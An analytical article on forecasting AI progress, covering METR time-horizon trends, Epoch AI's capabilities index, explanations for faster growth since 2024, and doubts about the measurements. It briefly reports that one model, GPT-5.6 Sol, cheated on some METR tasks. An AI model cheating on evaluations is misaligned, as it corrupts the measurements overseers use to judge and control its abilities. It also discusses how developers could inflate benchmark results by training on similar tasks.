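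METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The best model a year later would have a horizon of about 19 hours at the pace of the full series, or about 93 hours at the pace since 2024.

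### What METR measured in 2026

METR's test can't show which forecast was right, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. Forecasters can still compare the two trends with the AI models of early 2026.

Forecasters first have to account for a correction to METR's estimates. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the error raised their horizons by up to a quarter. The corrected horizon of Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours instead of 5.3. The table projects both trends from the corrected horizon and compares them with the METR estimates listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026. All figures are in hours.

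| Model, 2026 | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2024 | METR's estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 6 | 9 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 7 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4, March | 7 | 11 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 8 | 14 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

The two Anthropic models were above the faster trend. The models from Google and OpenAI were below both trends, but this is weak evidence against them, since the trends describe only the best model at each date. The evidence only weakly favours the faster trend, because the ranges for the first three models include both forecasts and the range for Mythos Preview barely excludes the slower one.

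The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on a few tasks. It failed some very short ones, which flattened its curve. When METR changed those failures to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Excluding METR's published tasks gave 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

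In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 if they are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes. By then the slower trend implied about 10 hours and the faster one about 26. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust.

### Four explanations for the faster growth

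In the yearly series, one high reading could be noise, a lasting shift in level or the start of faster growth. For AI progress, forecasters have several years of readings, but they still disagree about why growth sped up.

The first possibility is chance. Developers may have released several unusually good models in a short time, or METR's tasks may have happened to suit those models. If so, later models should fall back towards the old trend.

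The second interpretation is that a temporary factor has been added, usually reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used relatively little computing power for this at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training computation and its share doubles every quarter, it reaches 64% after six quarters and can't double again. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training computation. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

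A lasting break would mean that something changed permanently in how developers improve models, so the faster doubling time continues. The curve may instead steepen continuously, with no break at any date. If a model that can do longer tasks also gets better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes, each doubling may be easier than the last.

The next table starts from 320 minutes in November 2025. It assumes that the temporary factor lasts one more year and, for the steepening curve, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

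| Explanation | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Temporary factor | 93 hours | 340 hours |
| Lasting break | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Steepening curve | 175 hours | 490,000 hours |

The last figure is about 245 working years. The forecast based on chance is probably too high, because if chance explains the acceleration, some of Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would be luck. The temporary factor and the lasting break give the same forecast until the factor runs out, so a forecaster can't use a year of fast growth to tell which is right.

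In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project leaned towards the temporary factor. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then kept up the fast pace, and by April he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also showed no sign of a slowdown. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year.

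These months are weaker evidence against the temporary factor than they seem, because its supporters had not said exactly when it would end. Suppose a forecaster gave this explanation a 60% probability at the start of 2026 and thought the factor was equally likely to end in any of the next eight quarters. After three quarters without a slowdown, the probability falls only to 48%. A forecaster who had expected the factor to end by September would have had to abandon the explanation.

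The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November makes a simple slowdown harder to believe. But METR attributed most of it to AI speeding up research, which is a different cause from reinforcement learning, so one temporary factor may have replaced another. A series of such factors would look like a lasting break in the trend as long as developers kept finding new ones.

The evidence on steepening is mixed. METR's original paper found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but its data ended in March 2025. If growth had been steepening fast, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 should have fallen as it added newer models. The estimate barely changed, from 131 days in January 2026 to 129 in October, but the correction between those dates lowered recent horizons and may have hidden some steepening.

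*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth trends to results from models up to December 2025: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, two curves that steepen and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually exceed any horizon. A forecaster who prefers one of these trends therefore needs reasons from outside METR's data.

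### How Epoch AI dated the acceleration

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of its AI capabilities index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Of these, 17 had the highest score when they were released. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for it, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch describes as an acceleration of about 90%.

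A model with two slopes always fits the data at least as well as a model with one, because the two slopes can be equal. Epoch therefore used two scores that penalize a model for each extra parameter. The one-slope model has two parameters, a level and a slope. The two-slope model adds a second slope and a break date. Its better fit improves these scores by about 9.2 points.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a penalty of 2 points per parameter, so the model with a break keeps an advantage of 5.2 after losing 4 points for its two extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), an approximation based on the marginal likelihood, sets the penalty per parameter at the natural logarithm of the number of observations. For 17 observations that is 2.8, which leaves an advantage of about 3.5. Raising e to half of each advantage gives odds in favour of a break of 13.5 to 1 under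 AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. Using the BIC odds, a forecaster who started with even odds would end with an 85% probability of a break.

That is good but not overwhelming evidence for an acceleration, and it probably overstates the case for a break slightly, because searching 5,000 dates for the best one gives the model more freedom than the penalty for a single parameter accounts for. Epoch also repeated the comparison on 2,000 data sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original points. The two-slope model scored better in about 90% of them on the AIC and 80% on the BIC.

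The date of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of them came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just outside the interval. The method may explain the gap, because Epoch required the two lines to meet, so the model can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models raised the index by three points at once and also made it grow faster, the lines would meet about five months before the first reasoning model came out, since the slopes differ by 7.2 points a year.

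Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this restriction by comparing eight trend shapes, including separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a trend with a single break, and several steepening curves. Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, forecast the following months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This tests how well each shape predicts new data rather than how well it fits existing data, just as a reading for year 6 does in the yearly series.

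Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models had jumped ahead and were improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several steepening curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. This uncertainty matters less for a six-month forecast than for a three-year one, because the projections differ enormously over three years.

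Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. The WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The test also allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can reward models automatically during reinforcement learning. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that computers can't check.

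### Splitting the trend by how easily AI can check its work

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecasts by treating ease of verification as a separate variable. He had expected AI models' time horizons to be about four times as long on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he thought the factor was about 20, and that more than 100 was plausible.

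If METR's figure is 12 hours, a factor of four gives 48 hours, just over a working week, and a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt based the higher estimate partly on his own experiments. In two large software projects, models completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality.

Greenblatt explains the gap by a model's ability to test its own work. The model writes tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Easy checking also helps developers during training. He had not fully allowed for these two effects. He considered whether METR had given models poor tools, but concluded that most of the gap came from the tasks.

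This revision adds a variable. METR's trend is unchanged, and a second, higher trend describes easily checked tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, models reach a given horizon on these tasks about 17 months earlier than on METR's tasks. With a factor of four, the lead would have been eight months. Greenblatt also thinks the trend for easily checked tasks has begun to steepen, because there is no obvious limit to the length of task a model can complete if it can always find and repair its mistakes. If so, the gap will keep growing, and forecasters will have to model the second trend with its own relation between horizon and time.

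The split led him to expect more from AI in one area, but not the same improvement everywhere. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster. But much AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, and he thought models' judgement was improving much more slowly. He estimated that models' horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

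Epoch's finding on WeirdML fits this account, since a model limited to five attempts can't keep testing and repairing its work. Greenblatt also made a falsifiable forecast that horizons on these tasks would reach years to decades by the end of 2026. Checking it would require tasks far longer than any in METR's test, and estimates of how long people need to complete them.

### Did progress change, or the measure?

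Sceptics have a good example in METR's January 2026 update, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. Over the full series, the rate is 1.9 doublings per year. Since 2024, it is 3.4 with the old tasks and 4.1 with the updated set, so about a third of the apparent acceleration came from the update and the rest was already present with the old tasks.

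The estimates of task length are another weak point. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it found that one estimate in five misses the true length by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates will tend to be too high, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that METR counted only people who succeeded and gave them a limit of eight hours. That could make long tasks look shorter than they are.

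METR estimated the effect of the noise by adding more of it, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a data set with no noise. This correction lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

Lowering the final time-horizon estimate from 12 hours to 7.6 would not remove the acceleration. The reduction is about two thirds of a doubling, and horizons doubled about eight times in two years at the pace since 2024, so the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to about 97. But an error of that size could account for up to half of the apparent gain over the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly accepts that the trend is visible over several years but not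 over shorter periods. Forecasters can reasonably use METR's data to argue that growth since 2024 has been faster than before, but not to detect a further change within 2026.

*General capability* raises a more basic objection to the ECI. As with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on the scale, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. Suppose four models released a year apart score 10, 20, 30 and 40. Another scale could rank them in the same order but score them 10, 20, 40 and 60, and the rate of progress would seem to double after the second model. This is a serious problem for the figure of 90%, but less so for the claim that something changed in 2024, because time horizons also show an acceleration and their unit has a meaning of its own.

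The two measures could still share a flaw if developers train models on the kinds of tasks in the tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that for much of 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's data. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. The model's improvement at that work would be real, but a forecaster who extended the trend to other work would overestimate the model's progress there.

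A test of a different ability also produced a surprise in September 2026. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT), had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a 50% horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, which longer written reasoning can't explain. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the low end of the full range, which runs from 8 minutes to an hour, is above the forecast for 2028.
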